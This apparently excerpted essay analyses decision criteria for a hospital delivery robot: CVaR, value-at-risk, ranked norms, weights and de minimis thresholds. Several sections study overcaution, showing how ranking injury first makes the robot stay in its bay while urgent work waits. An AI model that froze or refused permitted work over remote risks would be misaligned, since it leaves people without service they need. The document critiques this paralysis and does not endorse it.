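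Law invariance raises a moral problem that is easy to miss when costs are read as money. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of injuring whoever sits at the desk it passes. On each run it can pass the same nurse's desk, or a desk chosen at random from a hundred. The distribution of costs is identical, so a law-invariant measure must score the two plans equally, although the first puts all the risk on one nurse. The designer cannot fix this by assigning a higher cost to unfair runs, because a run under either plan ends with one injured nurse or none, and the unfairness lies in how the risk was shared beforehand.

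### What a probability threshold breaks

A rule that ignores improbable outcomes also fails some of the axioms, depending on how the designer divides up the outcomes. For example, a designer might set the probability threshold at 0.2% and count all outcomes with the same cost as one outcome.

Suppose a robot damages equipment in 0.25% of runs, at a cost of 1,000. This probability is above the threshold, so the robot scores 2.5. A second robot has the same collisions, but in 0.1% of runs the collision also injures someone, at a further cost of 2,000. Its possible costs are 1,000, with probability 0.15%, and 3,000, with probability 0.1%. Both probabilities are below the threshold, so it scores 0 and appears safer than the first robot, even though it injures people. This violates comonotone additivity and monotonicity, which is probably the hardest of the six to give up.

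Subadditivity fails too. If two robots each have a 0.15% chance of an injury that costs 3,000, and the injuries never happen in the same run, each robot scores 0 but the pair scores 9.

The designer can avoid these results by fixing a list of outcomes in advance and applying the threshold to each entry, whatever its cost. If the probabilities of the remaining entries are then rescaled to add up to 1, the rule is an ordinary average over those entries and satisfies the first five axioms. But it fails law invariance, because the score depends on how finely the list divides the outcomes, as with the twenty doors on Route E.

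Another way to fix the rule is to discard the costliest outcomes until their total probability reaches 0.2%. Like value-at-risk, this version fails only subadditivity. Each of the two robots with a 0.15% chance of injury still scores 0. Together they have a 0.3% chance, but the rule can discard only 0.2%, so the pair scores about 3.

### Independence

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, also has an axiom about mixing options, called independence. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) explain it with a biased coin in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. If heads leads to the same lottery whichever option the agent picks, its choice should depend only on which lottery it prefers on tails.

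Expected cost satisfies independence, and the other three criteria do not. Suppose a robot on an errand must choose between a certain cost of 5 and a 0.3% chance of an injury that costs 3,000. If the robot ignores probabilities below 0.2%, it still counts the injury, at an expected cost of 9, and so accepts the certain cost. Suppose instead that a fair coin first decides whether the errand goes ahead. Before the toss, the chance of injury is 0.15%, so the robot ignores it and plans to take the risk. If the errand does go ahead, the chance is 0.3% again and the robot switches to the certain cost. A robot that minimises value-at-risk at the 0.2% level makes the same reversal, and one with a chance constraint at that level may do so too.

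CVaR violates independence less dramatically. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, by Křetínský and Meggendorfer, gives an example with payoffs, where higher is better. One plan always yields 5. The other yields 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Both average 5 over the worst 20% of cases, so an agent using CVaR at 20% is indifferent between them. If the agent chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, the average over the worst 20% falls to 3.75. Independence requires a mixture of two equally good plans to be exactly as good as either.

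The worst-case criterion fails in another way. If heads means a serious injury whatever the robot does, its choice on tails can't change the worst outcome, so the criterion gives the robot no reason to avoid bruising someone on tails.

A criterion that violates the independence axiom can lead an agent to make a plan and then abandon it, although nothing unexpected has happened. This is a practical problem for an agent that acts in many steps. The violation does not prove that the criterion is wrong, however, and Majumdar and Pavone note that people in experiments also depart from the predictions of expected utility theory.

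### Time consistency

A measure of risk is time-consistent if a plan that is less risky than another by that measure in every situation that can arise tomorrow is also less risky today. CVaR of the total cost does not have this property. Majumdar and Pavone show this with a small tree of possible futures and a tail level of 2/3. Their example has only one plan, which counts as acceptable if its CVaR is at most 0. The plan is acceptable in both states the robot can reach after the first step, but not at the start.

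The same thing can happen to the hospital robot. Let a plan be acceptable if its CVaR, again at a tail level of 2/3, is at most 10. A lift takes the robot to the east or west wing with equal probability.

- In the east wing, the cost is 20 with probability 1/3 and 0 with probability 2/3.
- In the west wing, it is 11 with probability 1/3 and 9 with probability 2/3.

In the east wing, the worst two-thirds of runs average (20 + 0) / 2 = 10. In the west wing, they average (11 + 9) / 2 = 10, so the plan is acceptable in both. But before the robot enters the lift, the worst two-thirds of all runs consist of the 20s (probability 1/6), the 11s (1/6) and the 9s (1/3), and they average 12.25. The robot therefore rejects the plan, even though it would accept it after arriving in either wing.

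This happens because the tail changes. At the start, the worst two-thirds of runs include every run in the west wing but only a third of those in the east. Once the robot is in the west wing, the tail excludes the mildest third of the runs there.

Majumdar and Pavone also want a robot's best action not to depend on events that can no longer happen. They warn that without these two properties a robot may deliberately incur losses, or treat a state as dangerous when it would turn out well in every case. Expected cost and worst case are both time-consistent, because an average of averages is the overall average and a maximum of maxima is the overall maximum. Criteria that fall between these two can fail to be time-consistent.

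### Applying CVaR at every step

One way to restore consistency is to apply the measure step by step, working back from the end. If *Z*₀, *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and so on are the costs of the successive steps, the risk is:

*Z*₀ + ρ(*Z*₁ + ρ(*Z*₂ + …))

In the lift example, both wings have a CVaR of 10, so the stepwise CVaR at the start is also 10, and the robot accepts the plan at every stage. But stepwise CVaR is a different criterion from CVaR of the total, and the two can give very different values.

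Suppose a harm has a cost of 1 and occurs only if two things go wrong in succession, each with probability 1%. The harm has a probability of 0.0001, so the CVaR of the total at 5% is 0.0001 / 0.05 = 0.002. The stepwise calculation begins after the first failure, where the CVaR is 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2. At the start, there is a 1% chance of reaching that state, so the stepwise CVaR is 0.01 × 0.2 / 0.05 = 0.04, which is twenty times the CVaR of the total.

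CVaR of the total gives the adversary one budget of 20 for the whole run, while stepwise CVaR gives it a new budget of 20 at every step. Stepwise CVaR can therefore give almost full weight to an improbable harm that requires many failures in a row. If each failure has a probability of 5%, the adversary can make each one certain. Ten in a row would happen about once in ten trillion runs, but the stepwise measure treats them as certain, as a worst-case planner would.

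Repetition has a similar effect. Suppose a robot runs 1,000 errands, each with an independent 0.1% chance of an injury that has a cost of 1. The expected number of injuries is 1. The worst 5% of such series average about 3.5 injuries, which is the CVaR of the total. Stepwise CVaR assigns 0.02 to each errand, or 20 in total. CVaR at 5% is therefore 20 times the expected cost if the designer counts each errand as one run, but only about 3.5 times if the designer counts the whole series as one run.

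Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, consider stepwise policies harder to interpret and often too conservative. The stepwise form is not always stricter, however, since in the lift example the stepwise figure is 10 and the total figure is 12.25. Majumdar and Pavone recommend the stepwise form for sequences of decisions but concede that its meaning is less clear. This seems a serious drawback for norms, because a hospital can compare the average over the worst 5% of runs with its accident records, while the stepwise figure does not correspond to any identifiable share of runs.

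### Why CVaR needs memory

The criteria also differ in how hard it is to find the best plan. Backward planning works for expected cost and, with a maximum in place of the average, for the worst case. Under both criteria, the best action depends only on the present state. Under CVaR of the total cost, it can also depend on the cost so far.

Suppose a robot reaches a junction having already incurred a cost of 5, with probability 0.9, or 10, with probability 0.1. It can wait, at a certain cost of 2, or go ahead, with a 10% chance of a further cost of 10. These are the CVaRs of its four possible plans at a tail level of 10%:

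| If the cost so far is 5 | If the cost so far is 10 | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 12 |
| Wait | Go ahead | 11 |
| Go ahead | Wait | 14.7 |
| Go ahead | Go ahead | 15.5 |

The best plan is to wait after a cost of 5 and go ahead after a cost of 10. The runs that begin with a cost of 10 are exactly the worst 10%, so only their average cost matters, and going ahead lowers that average. This is an uncomfortable way to follow norms, because a robot that has already done serious harm becomes more willing to risk the next person's safety. Shakerinava and colleagues' memorylessness axiom excludes such behaviour by requiring that past events not affect preferences about the future.

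The usual solution, which Bäuerle and Ott published in 2011, is to add the running total of costs to the state, so that the plan needs no other memory of the past. The planner fixes a cut-off *z*, finds the plan with the lowest expected cost in excess of *z*, and then searches for the best *z*. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) proves that, for a class of risk measures on the total cost, some optimal plan uses no randomisation and depends on the past only through the accumulated cost.

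Still, the running total can take any value in a range, which greatly enlarges the problem. In Bäuerle and Ott's version, a learning agent also receives no feedback until the run is over. Muni and colleagues rearrange the calculation to score each step by the change in how far the running total exceeds the cut-off. They divide the range into a grid, with a proven limit on the resulting error, and a single computation then covers every tail level.

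Some problems need no extra memory. In *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026), the agent only decides when to stop, and its reward depends only on the time and state at which it stops. No reward accumulates before then, so the agent can decide from the current state and time alone.

### A popular shortcut that fails

For several years many researchers used a different method, which Chow and co-authors proposed in 2015. It tracks the tail level, α, instead of the running cost. After each step, the planner updates α according to how much of the adversary's budget went into reaching the new state. Because α always lies between 0 and 1, it is much easier to put on a grid than the running cost. Several papers offered proofs that the method finds the best plan if the grid is fine enough.

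*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that the shortcut can give the wrong value, however fine the grid. Its counterexample has a single decision and a tail level of 50%. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In one, it always receives 10. In the other, it can take 0 for certain or a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4. The worst half of cases averages 0 if the agent takes the certain 0, and −14 if it gambles. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the shortcut gives 4.

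The shortcut is wrong because it lets the agent choose after the adversary, which favours the agent. In CVaR, the agent commits to a plan and the adversary then chooses the worst probabilities for it. With the shortcut, if the adversary puts most of the weight on the state where the agent has a choice, the agent gambles, because the gamble is worth 40 on average. If the adversary shifts weight away from that state, the agent takes the 0. No real plan can do both, so the shortcut overstates how safe the agent can be.

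The method does evaluate a fixed plan correctly, and a similar one works for value-at-risk. Methods that track the running total are unaffected. But many published algorithms relied on the shortcut, and Hau and colleagues mention an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. Godbout and Durand later proved that the difficulty is not limited to particular algorithms. In a decision problem they describe, no single plan based on the state and the current tail level is optimal for every starting tail level, and they advise training a separate plan for each level of risk.

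### Several norms: limits or ranks

An agent with several norms could have a separate CVaR limit for each. Křetínský and Meggendorfer studied this for runs whose payoff depends only on where they end, or on a long-run average. With one norm, a planner can find the best plan in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with problem size, and the plan needs neither memory nor randomisation. With many norms the problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method is known. It is hard because independence fails. Mixing two good plans can worsen the CVaR, so a set of limits can force the agent into a series of all-or-nothing choices, which can encode hard logic puzzles. This does not happen when the limits are only on expected values, and the problem can then be solved in polynomial time.

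With any kind of limit, the best plan may also have to randomise. Suppose a hospital limits the probability that its robot causes an injury to 0.1% per run. At a junction, the fast route has a 0.2% chance of injury and the slow route has none. The best plan within the limit is to choose between them by tossing a fair coin. If the robot starts somewhere that gives it only a 50% chance of reaching the junction, it can take the fast route every time it gets there. The best choice at the junction therefore depends on where the robot started.

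Ranked norms avoid both complications. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that if an agent compares expected violations norm by norm, in order of rank, some plan is best from every starting state and needs neither memory nor randomisation. They trace the difference to the axioms. Constrained problems violate both independence and continuity, the requirement that small enough changes in probability never cause a jump in preference. Ranked norms violate only continuity, which simple optimal plans do not require. If the agent compared the CVaR of violations for each norm instead of their expectation, independence would fail and the agent would again need memory.

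The theorem also assumes that the agent discounts the future for every norm. This assumption suits safety poorly, because a designer who cares about the probability of ever injuring someone would not want to give later injuries less weight. In the paper's model of a critically unsafe outcome, the probability of staying safe is not discounted, so the theorem as stated does not apply to it.

*Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) treats two problems without discounting. In one, the agent maximises its probability of reaching a target and then minimises the expected number of steps among the runs that succeed. In the other, it maximises its probability of staying safe and then its average reward. The method removes every action that no optimal plan for the first objective would use, then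 optimises the second objective using the remaining actions. It takes polynomial time and needs only two calls to existing software.

The test case is a robot on a frozen lake, which has to reach a gem without falling into a hole. When it tries to move in one direction, it slips to each side with probability 0.1. A standard tool found a plan with the highest possible chance of reaching the gem, but the plan took 345 steps on average, because wandering on safe ice does not lower that chance. A plan that also minimised the number of steps, as the second objective, had the same chance of success and took 34 steps.

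## Ranked norms and paralysis by remote risks

Ranking an agent's norms keeps its best plans simple, but it can prevent the agent from doing anything useful. Often every useful action carries some remote risk of breaking the top norm, while doing nothing appears to carry none. The agent then does nothing, regardless of what the useful actions would achieve, a failure that philosophers call paralysis.

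### Dropping the continuity axiom

Ordinary expected utility theory includes the continuity axiom, which says that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If A is a prompt delivery, B a late one and C an injury, then there must be some chance of injury, perhaps one in a million or one in a trillion, at which a prompt delivery with that risk is exactly as good as a late delivery with none. A designer rejects continuity if they think that any chance of injury, however small, makes the prompt delivery worse than the late one.

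In 1954, Melvin Hausner worked out what remains of expected utility theory without the continuity axiom. As Shakerinava and colleagues present his theorem, the agent must still be able to compare any two gambles, and its preferences must be transitive and satisfy independence. Such an agent behaves as if it gave each outcome a list of numbers, averaged each entry separately, and compared the averages in order of rank. If continuity also holds, one number per outcome is enough, and the result is ordinary expected utility. So a designer who accepts the other axioms but refuses to trade injuries against delays at any rate is committed to ranked averages.

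The theorem leaves the number of ranks open. Shakerinava and colleagues arrive at two by adding an axiom called Safety First, which singles out one outcome, *o*†, as critically unsafe. For any gambles *p* and *q* that have only safe outcomes, and any probability ε > 0:

ε*o*† + (1 − ε)*p* ≺ *q*

The symbol ≺ means "is worse than". Here *p* can be the best safe gamble and *q* the worst, and ε can be arbitrarily small.

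Safety First compares a risky plan only with a perfectly safe one, but independence extends it to pairs of risky plans. Suppose one plan has a 0.02% chance of the unsafe outcome and another has a 0.01% chance. By independence, the agent can ignore the 0.01% chance they share. The first plan then still has some chance of the unsafe outcome and the second has none, so the second is better by Safety First. The agent therefore always chooses the plan with the highest probability of staying safe, and uses expected utility only to break exact ties.

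Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with a small planning problem in which some states carry a 10% chance of disaster. From one starting point, the agent gives up a high reward on the right because the left is safer. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it pursues the reward.

They consider ranked objectives appropriate only when the objectives cannot be traded off, and concede that such cases may be less common in practice. Most people probably do trade off remote risks of injury against other goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral decisions gives the example of driving a friend to the airport, which is permissible even though the driver might hit and kill a pedestrian on the way.

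### The four routes with injury ranked first

The hospital robot with the urgent sample had three routes and the option of staying put. Suppose its designers now rank injury above everything else, and put discourtesy and lateness together on a lower rank. Each option then has two expected costs:

| Option | Injury | Discourtesy and lateness |
|---|---|---|
| A: entrance hall | 3 | 0 |
| B: waiting room | 1 | 0 |
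| C: ward corridor | 0.01 | 1.8 |
| D: stay put | 0 | 5 |

The robot stays put because 0 is less than 0.01. It would do the same if lateness cost 5 million, since it never compares the values in the second column. Even if the hospital made the ward corridor a thousand times safer, the robot would still not enter it.

A robot that ranks injury first also freezes if it uses the worst case or CVaR instead of expected cost. The worst injury on Route C costs 100 and the CVaR of its injury cost at 5% is 0.2, while staying put scores 0 on both. Safety First also selects staying put. It has a single unsafe outcome, so it treats a bruise and a serious injury alike if the designer classes both as unsafe. It then ranks Route A, with a 0.1% chance of injury, above Route B, with 2%, and ranks staying put above both.

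Now suppose that a late sample delays the result, which gives the patient a 0.02% chance of an injury with a cost of 100. Staying put now has an expected injury cost of 0.02, twice that of Route C, so the robot sets off down the ward corridor even though nothing about the corridor has changed.

Paralysis therefore depends on how the designer models inaction. The robot freezes if every useful plan has a positive chance of violating the top norm, some useless plan has a lower chance, and the robot treats even the smallest difference as decisive. In the example, the robot switches between working and freezing when the chance that lateness injures the patient reaches 0.01%. A robot with ranked norms may thus work or freeze depending on a risk that few hospitals could estimate precisely enough. To distinguish a risk of 0.009% from one of 0.011% with reasonable confidence, they would need about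 two million recorded cases of each.

The wording of the norm matters as much as the figures. A robot that stays in its bay complies with "do not injure people", even if a patient dies waiting. Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which Shakerinava and colleagues mention as a forerunner of ranked objectives, also forbids a robot to let someone come to harm "through inaction". Under that wording, the patient's death counts, so staying put is no longer automatically safe. Standing still can also endanger people directly, as when a car stops on a motorway.

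### The case against absolute prohibitions

The same difficulty arises in absolutist moral theories, which forbid certain kinds of act whatever the consequences. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) asked what such a theory implies when someone cannot be sure that an act is of the forbidden kind. In their best-known case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia retells, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. The theory calls for killing a deliberate aggressor but absolutely forbids killing an innocent threat, and the person with the rifle does not know which the skier is.

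If any chance that the target is innocent rules out shooting, ten people die to spare someone who is almost certainly a murderer. Inaction counts as safe only because the norm prohibits killing but doesn't prohibit failing to rescue. The robot's waiting in its bay while a patient deteriorates counts as safe for the same reason.

Huemer's (2010) *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* uses criminal trials instead, partly because many absolutists would permit shooting even an innocent skier. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they did not commit. Courts can never be certain of a defendant's guilt, so if the prohibition applies at any positive probability of innocence, they can never permissibly punish anyone. If it applies only when innocence is certain, it hardly ever applies, and there is little point in making it absolute. A threshold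 between the two allows risks that are each acceptable but add up to an unacceptable one.

An absolutist might reply that a court that convicts on strong evidence does not *knowingly* punish an innocent person, because it doesn't know that any particular defendant is innocent. Huemer answers that whoever sets up a system of courts knows that it will punish some innocent people. Similarly, a hospital that buys a fleet of robots can't predict which run will injure someone, but it can be nearly sure that one will over enough runs.

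Huemer's argument contains two versions of the rule against any risk. In the first, an act is wrong if there is any chance that it is of the forbidden kind, whatever the alternatives. Any act might break a promise that the agent has forgotten, so an absolute duty to keep promises would make every act wrong. In the second, an agent choosing between a risky act and one that certainly complies must choose the one that complies. Only the second version leads to paralysis in the sense of requiring the agent to do a specific, useless act.

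Some absolutists try to avoid paralysis by forbidding only what an agent can be certain of avoiding. According to an absolute form of the doctrine of double effect, it is always wrong to harm innocent people intentionally, but sometimes permissible to harm them as a foreseen side effect. A pilot who bombs a military target may not know whether civilians will die, but can know that their deaths are not the aim. Huemer objects that agents can still be unsure whether they are violating this prohibition, as when they deliberately harm someone who is probably, but not certainly, guilty.

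That objection is weak against a delivery robot, which never needs to injure anyone to do its job. A top-ranked norm against intentional injury would leave the robot free to move. But the hospital worries mainly about accidents, which such a norm does not cover. The designer would have to cover accidents with a lower-ranked norm, and would then face the original choice again.

### Two other failures

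An agent with ranked norms can fail in two further ways that resemble paralysis. In one, the agent keeps working but its lower norms have no effect. Suppose the robot must choose between two corridors with injury risks of 0.0100% and 0.0101%, and only the second gets the sample there on time. The robot takes the first, however late the sample will be. Lateness would matter only if the two risks were exactly equal. Exact ties are common in small models, where designers give many states the same round number, but rare when probabilities come from data. Some designers therefore allow slack, treating a small enough difference on the top norm as a tie.

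Huemer gives a more dramatic example, based on Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser benefits can make up for the loss of one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Suppose a donor holds this view and has to choose between relieving poverty and funding an art school that might produce a masterpiece. Training almost anyone has some chance of producing a masterpiece, so if any chance is enough, all charitable money should go to art. The donor still acts, but poverty has no influence on the decision. A robot with a top-ranked duty to prevent all harm would behave similarly, because there is always another remote hazard to look for. Rewording a prohibition to include harm through inaction can therefore end the robot's paralysis but leave it no time for deliveries.

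The other failure, in which the robot rates all options as equally bad, happens if the designer gives injury an infinite cost instead of a separate rank. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so a 0.01% risk and a 2% risk have the same expected cost. If one option has no risk, the robot takes it. If every option has some risk, they all tie and the robot may take any of them, including the most dangerous. A flat prohibition on every risky act also fails in that case, because it leaves no permitted option.

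The following table shows what the hospital robot does under each of these rules, and under two that simply add up weighted costs.

| Rule | Waiting injures no one, lateness costs 5 | Waiting injures no one, lateness costs 5,000 | Waiting has a 0.02% chance of injury, lateness costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury ranked first | Stays put | Stays put | Route C |
| Injury has infinite cost | Stays put | Stays put | All four tie |
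| Any risk of injury forbidden | Stays put | Stays put | Nothing permitted |
| Injury costs multiplied by 1,000, then added | Stays put | Route C | Route C |
| Injury costs added unchanged | Route B | Route B | Route B |

A designer who tested the robot only in the situation of the first column could not tell the first four rules apart.

### What ranked expected value rescues

The philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach gives the most developed defence of ranking. *Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2017) argues that theories with strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance under risk if they draw more on decision theory. The doctoral thesis *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) sets out the argument in full and divides the critics' case into three problems. The permissiveness problem is that all risky options come out equally acceptable. The low-risk problem is that a negligible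 chance of violating a priority rules out a sensible option. The agglomeration problem, which arises once a theory sets a probability threshold, is that individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one.

Lee-Stronach imagines an official deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving vehicles. Passengers would enjoy it, but more pedestrians might die, and the official believes that no amount of enjoyment could justify a death. If a death has infinite disvalue and both options carry some risk of death, both have an expected value of minus infinity, so both are permitted. Lee-Stronach attributes this result to the use of infinite values. The official's moral theory holds only that avoiding deaths takes priority over enjoyment, and infinite disvalue is one of several ways to represent that priority.

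Ranked expected value represents the priority of safety with finite numbers. Lee-Stronach gives each outcome a value for safety and a value for satisfaction, and the official compares the averages for safety first. Suppose pedestrians are careless with probability 0.05 under either policy, and that in that event the safety value is −1,000 under the higher limit and −2 under the present one. The averages are −50 and −0.1, so the official keeps the present limit. This completely solves the permissiveness problem, because the theory can distinguish between the options even though both carry some risk.

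The low-risk problem is harder. In Lee-Stronach's illustration, raising the limit would make pedestrians so alert that only a 0.001 chance of carelessness remained, while keeping it would leave a chance of 0.45. Expected safety is now −1 if the limit is raised and −0.9 if it is kept, so the official must still keep it. This example shows the problem only weakly, because the higher limit has worse expected safety and many people without ranked norms might agree with the verdict. The problem is clearer if the averages are −0.9001 and −0.9, because the official must then refuse any benefit to passengers, however large, to avoid a difference in expected safety of 0.0001.

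To address this problem, Lee-Stronach introduces a probability threshold below which the official ignores a possibility. The justification is practical, since people have limited time and judgment and protect the public better if they do not attend to every remote danger. Lee-Stronach concedes that the argument is weaker for more capable agents, who might handle extremely small probabilities without difficulty. The argument therefore does not justify leaving a one-in-a-billion risk out of a robot's planning when the planner can easily compute it.

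Lee-Stronach's later paper, *Morality, Uncertainty*, generalises the defence by distinguishing two kinds of absolutism. One forbids an act because of its own features, whatever the alternatives, and the other forbids an act if a less wrongful one is available. The thesis illustrates the difference with a case in which someone has to play Russian roulette on an unwilling victim with either five or six bullets in the revolver. A theory of the first kind forbids both options and so gives no guidance. A theory of the second kind requires using five bullets, although it can still treat the act as wrong and as grounds for shame or compensation.

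The later paper proves that ranked expected value meets several conditions that the critics had said no absolutist theory could meet together. The theory always gives a verdict, never ranks a more wrongful act higher when it is otherwise no better, and treats morally equivalent acts alike. It also permits some risky acts and forbids others.

The condition about permitting risky acts requires only that in *some* situation an act with a positive chance of violating a constraint is permissible. Ranked expected value meets this condition in situations where every option is risky, as when a late sample may injure the patient. If staying put has no risk, the theory still requires the robot to stay put. So the proof shows that ranking does not always lead to paralysis, but it does not remove the paralysis where it occurs. Lee-Stronach accepts that under this rule the slightest prospect of doing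 right outweighs any prospect of doing good, and asks what could justify such a strict hierarchy.

The proposed answer is that doing good has value only if one wrongs nobody. The happiness of a whole society would not count in favour of torturing a child to produce it. This is plausible for certain wrongs, but it seems to support something weaker than a strict ranking of risks. On Route C, the robot injures nobody in 9,999 runs out of 10,000. The condition holds in those runs, so a prompt delivery keeps its full value, and the average loss is only one ten-thousandth of that value. The delivery would lose its value in every run only if exposing someone to the risk were itself a wrong, even when no harm follows. Some philosophers think reckless endangerment is such a wrong, but this is much less plausible for a robot driving slowly down an ordinary corridor.

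### Very large weights instead of ranks

Huemer recommends replacing ranks with finite weights, each multiplied by the probability of the violation. Justice and individual rights can still be so weighty that only extreme circumstances outweigh them, but a sufficiently remote risk no longer settles the choice by itself.

Suppose the designers multiply all injury costs in the four-route example by *w* and add the result to the other costs. Routes A, B and C then cost 3*w*, *w* and 0.01*w* + 1.8, and staying put costs 5. The robot takes Route B when *w* is below about 1.8, takes Route C from there up to 320, and stays put above 320. A large weight can therefore keep the robot from moving, just as a rank can, but the weight at which this happens depends on the cost of lateness and the chance of injury. If lateness costs 5,000, the robot keeps using Route C until *w* reaches about 500,000. If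 lateness costs 5 but engineers reduce the chance of running over a foot from one in ten thousand to one in a million, the limit rises from 320 to 32,000, so the safer robot keeps working at larger weights.

In any single problem with a limited number of plans, some finite weight leads to the same choice as a ranking. Shakerinava and colleagues note that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. But no finite weight works for every problem, because the difference in risk between two plans can be arbitrarily small. In their vacuum-cleaning simulation, Kasenberg and Scheutz gave the norm against injury a weight of 40,000. At that weight, a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the norm counts for 0.04, far less than breaking the cleanliness norm once.

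Shakerinava and colleagues compare the methods on a path-planning problem with a danger zone between the agent and its target. The ranked agent goes all the way around the zone. An agent that pays a penalty for risk takes a shorter path through part of it. An agent with a limit on its risk may take either path, depending on the limit, and takes the ranked agent's path if the limit is zero. The researchers present the ranked path as the safest, which it is by construction. Whether it is the best path depends on how long the detour is and how dangerous the zone is.

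A designer who uses weights can still ensure that no number of late samples outweighs an injury, by capping the total value of the lesser good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, the value of saving lives never exceeds 100 however many people are saved, and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. An act that is certain to kill an innocent person is then never permissible, but one with a risk of up to 10% of doing so may be, if it saves enough people. In general, the highest risk that the agent will accept is the cap divided by the disvalue of the violation. With the cap at 100, a limit of 0.1% requires a disvalue of 100,000. The prohibition remains absolute when outcomes are certain but allows trade-offs when they are not, which is probably closer to what most people mean by an absolute rule.

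Capping has its own difficulty with repeated choices, which Lee-Stronach illustrates with donations. A donor gives $1,000 to a charity that reliably cures headaches, a benefit worth about 5, instead of one with a 1% chance of saving a life, which has an expected value of 0.1. The donor then receives another $1,000. If the headaches already cured count towards the cap, curing more adds only about 0.001, so the second gift should go to the other charity. If they do not count, the donor should spend the second gift, and every later one, on curing headaches.

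The hospital would have to make the same choice for its robot. If the cap covers all the robot's deliveries, each success reduces the value the next one can add, while the risk of injury per run stays the same. After enough successful deliveries, the robot would again stay in its bay. If the cap resets for each delivery, the robot keeps working, but the rule doesn't limit how many people it injures over the years.

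## Ignoring negligible probabilities

A robot that ranks avoiding injury above all other norms can become paralyzed, and the main proposed solution is a negligible-probability threshold. The robot ignores every possible injury whose probability is below the threshold. Some options then tie at zero injury risk, and the robot uses its lower-ranked norms to choose between them. Risk analysts call the ignored risks *de minimis*.

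In the four-route example with injury ranked first, the robot's choice depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Injuries the robot ignores | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | None | D: stay put |
| 0.05% | The foot on Route C | C: ward corridor |
| 0.2% | The foot on Route C and the serious injury on Route A | A: entrance hall |
| 3% | All of them | A and B tie |

With a threshold of 0.2%, Routes A and C and staying put all score zero for injury. The robot then chooses Route A because it involves no delay or discourtesy, even though its expected injury cost of 3 is the highest of the four options. The threshold is meant to correct overcaution, but here it gives a sensible result only between 0.01% and 0.1%, and a designer who sets one threshold for every errand cannot know where that range will lie for the next one.

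### Where to draw the line

*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) discusses ways of setting the threshold below which risks are ignored that Martin Peterson had rejected. The simplest is a fixed number such as one in a million, but it is hard to see why anyone should ignore a risk of 1.0 in a million and not one of 1.00001 in a million. Another is to ignore artificial risks that are no greater than natural risks of the same kind. But some natural risks, such as radon gas, are serious, and some artificial risks have no natural counterpart.

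The remaining proposal is to ignore a risk if nobody could later establish whether it had caused harm. Suppose three substances each raise the risk of death by 0.5 percentage points, from baselines of about 0%, 1% and 10%. Investigators could identify the victims of the first substance and estimate the number of victims of the second, but they could not distinguish the effect of the third from chance. The proposal would therefore ignore the risk from the third substance, although it is as large as the risk from each of the others.

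Peterson concludes that the limit below which risks can be ignored is vague, though some risks, such as one in a trillion, are clearly below it. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that whether even a risk this small is negligible depends on how many people bear it. If 10²⁰ people each faced a one-in-a-trillion risk of death, about 100 million would be expected to die. A vague limit also can't be implemented in a planner, which requires a numerical threshold.

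A sharp threshold makes the robot very sensitive to estimation errors. Suppose the threshold is 0.05% and the true chance of running over a foot is 0.04%, so the robot should ignore it. Engineers who watch 10,000 runs will see four such accidents on average, but they have about a 37% chance of seeing five or more. Their estimate would then be at least 0.05%, and the robot would stay in its bay no matter how urgent the sample was.

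### Two arguments for a threshold

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney derives a threshold instead of choosing one, using stochastic dominance, a way of comparing options without averaging. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The tickets are equally likely to pay at least $1, but only the second can pay $2, so the second dominates.

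In Tarsney's main example, someone has tickets for a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. The game is worth 20 and an afternoon of painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise is better than any such benefit, and breaking one is worse than any such loss. If the probability of having promised is 0.5, the chances of doing at least this well are:

| Option | At least 5 | At least 20 | A promise kept |
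|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to the game | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting dominates if the probability of having promised meets a threshold of 0.5. At 0.49, neither option dominates, because the game has a 0.51 chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has only a 0.49 chance. The threshold falls to 0.4 if the home team has a one-in-three chance of losing and a loss would make the game worth −10.

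This is a principled answer to the charge that any threshold is arbitrary, and it avoids paralysis because a slight chance of breaking a promise does not by itself determine the decision. But a threshold of 0.5 is far too lenient for a hospital. Tarsney agrees that a judge should not disregard a 0.49 probability that a defendant is innocent, and presents the threshold as a minimum to which people can add stricter principles. Tarsney also reports that if the agent is uncertain enough about the other values at stake, the threshold can be arbitrarily close to zero and vary with the severity of the violation. The designer would then have to estimate how uncertain the robot should be.

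The derivation also assumes that keeping a promise has enormous positive value. If painting were worth 5 whether or not there had been a promise, it would dominate only if the promise were certain. A robot that stays in its bay does nothing comparable to keeping a promise, so for the robot the argument only weakly supports even a threshold of 0.5.

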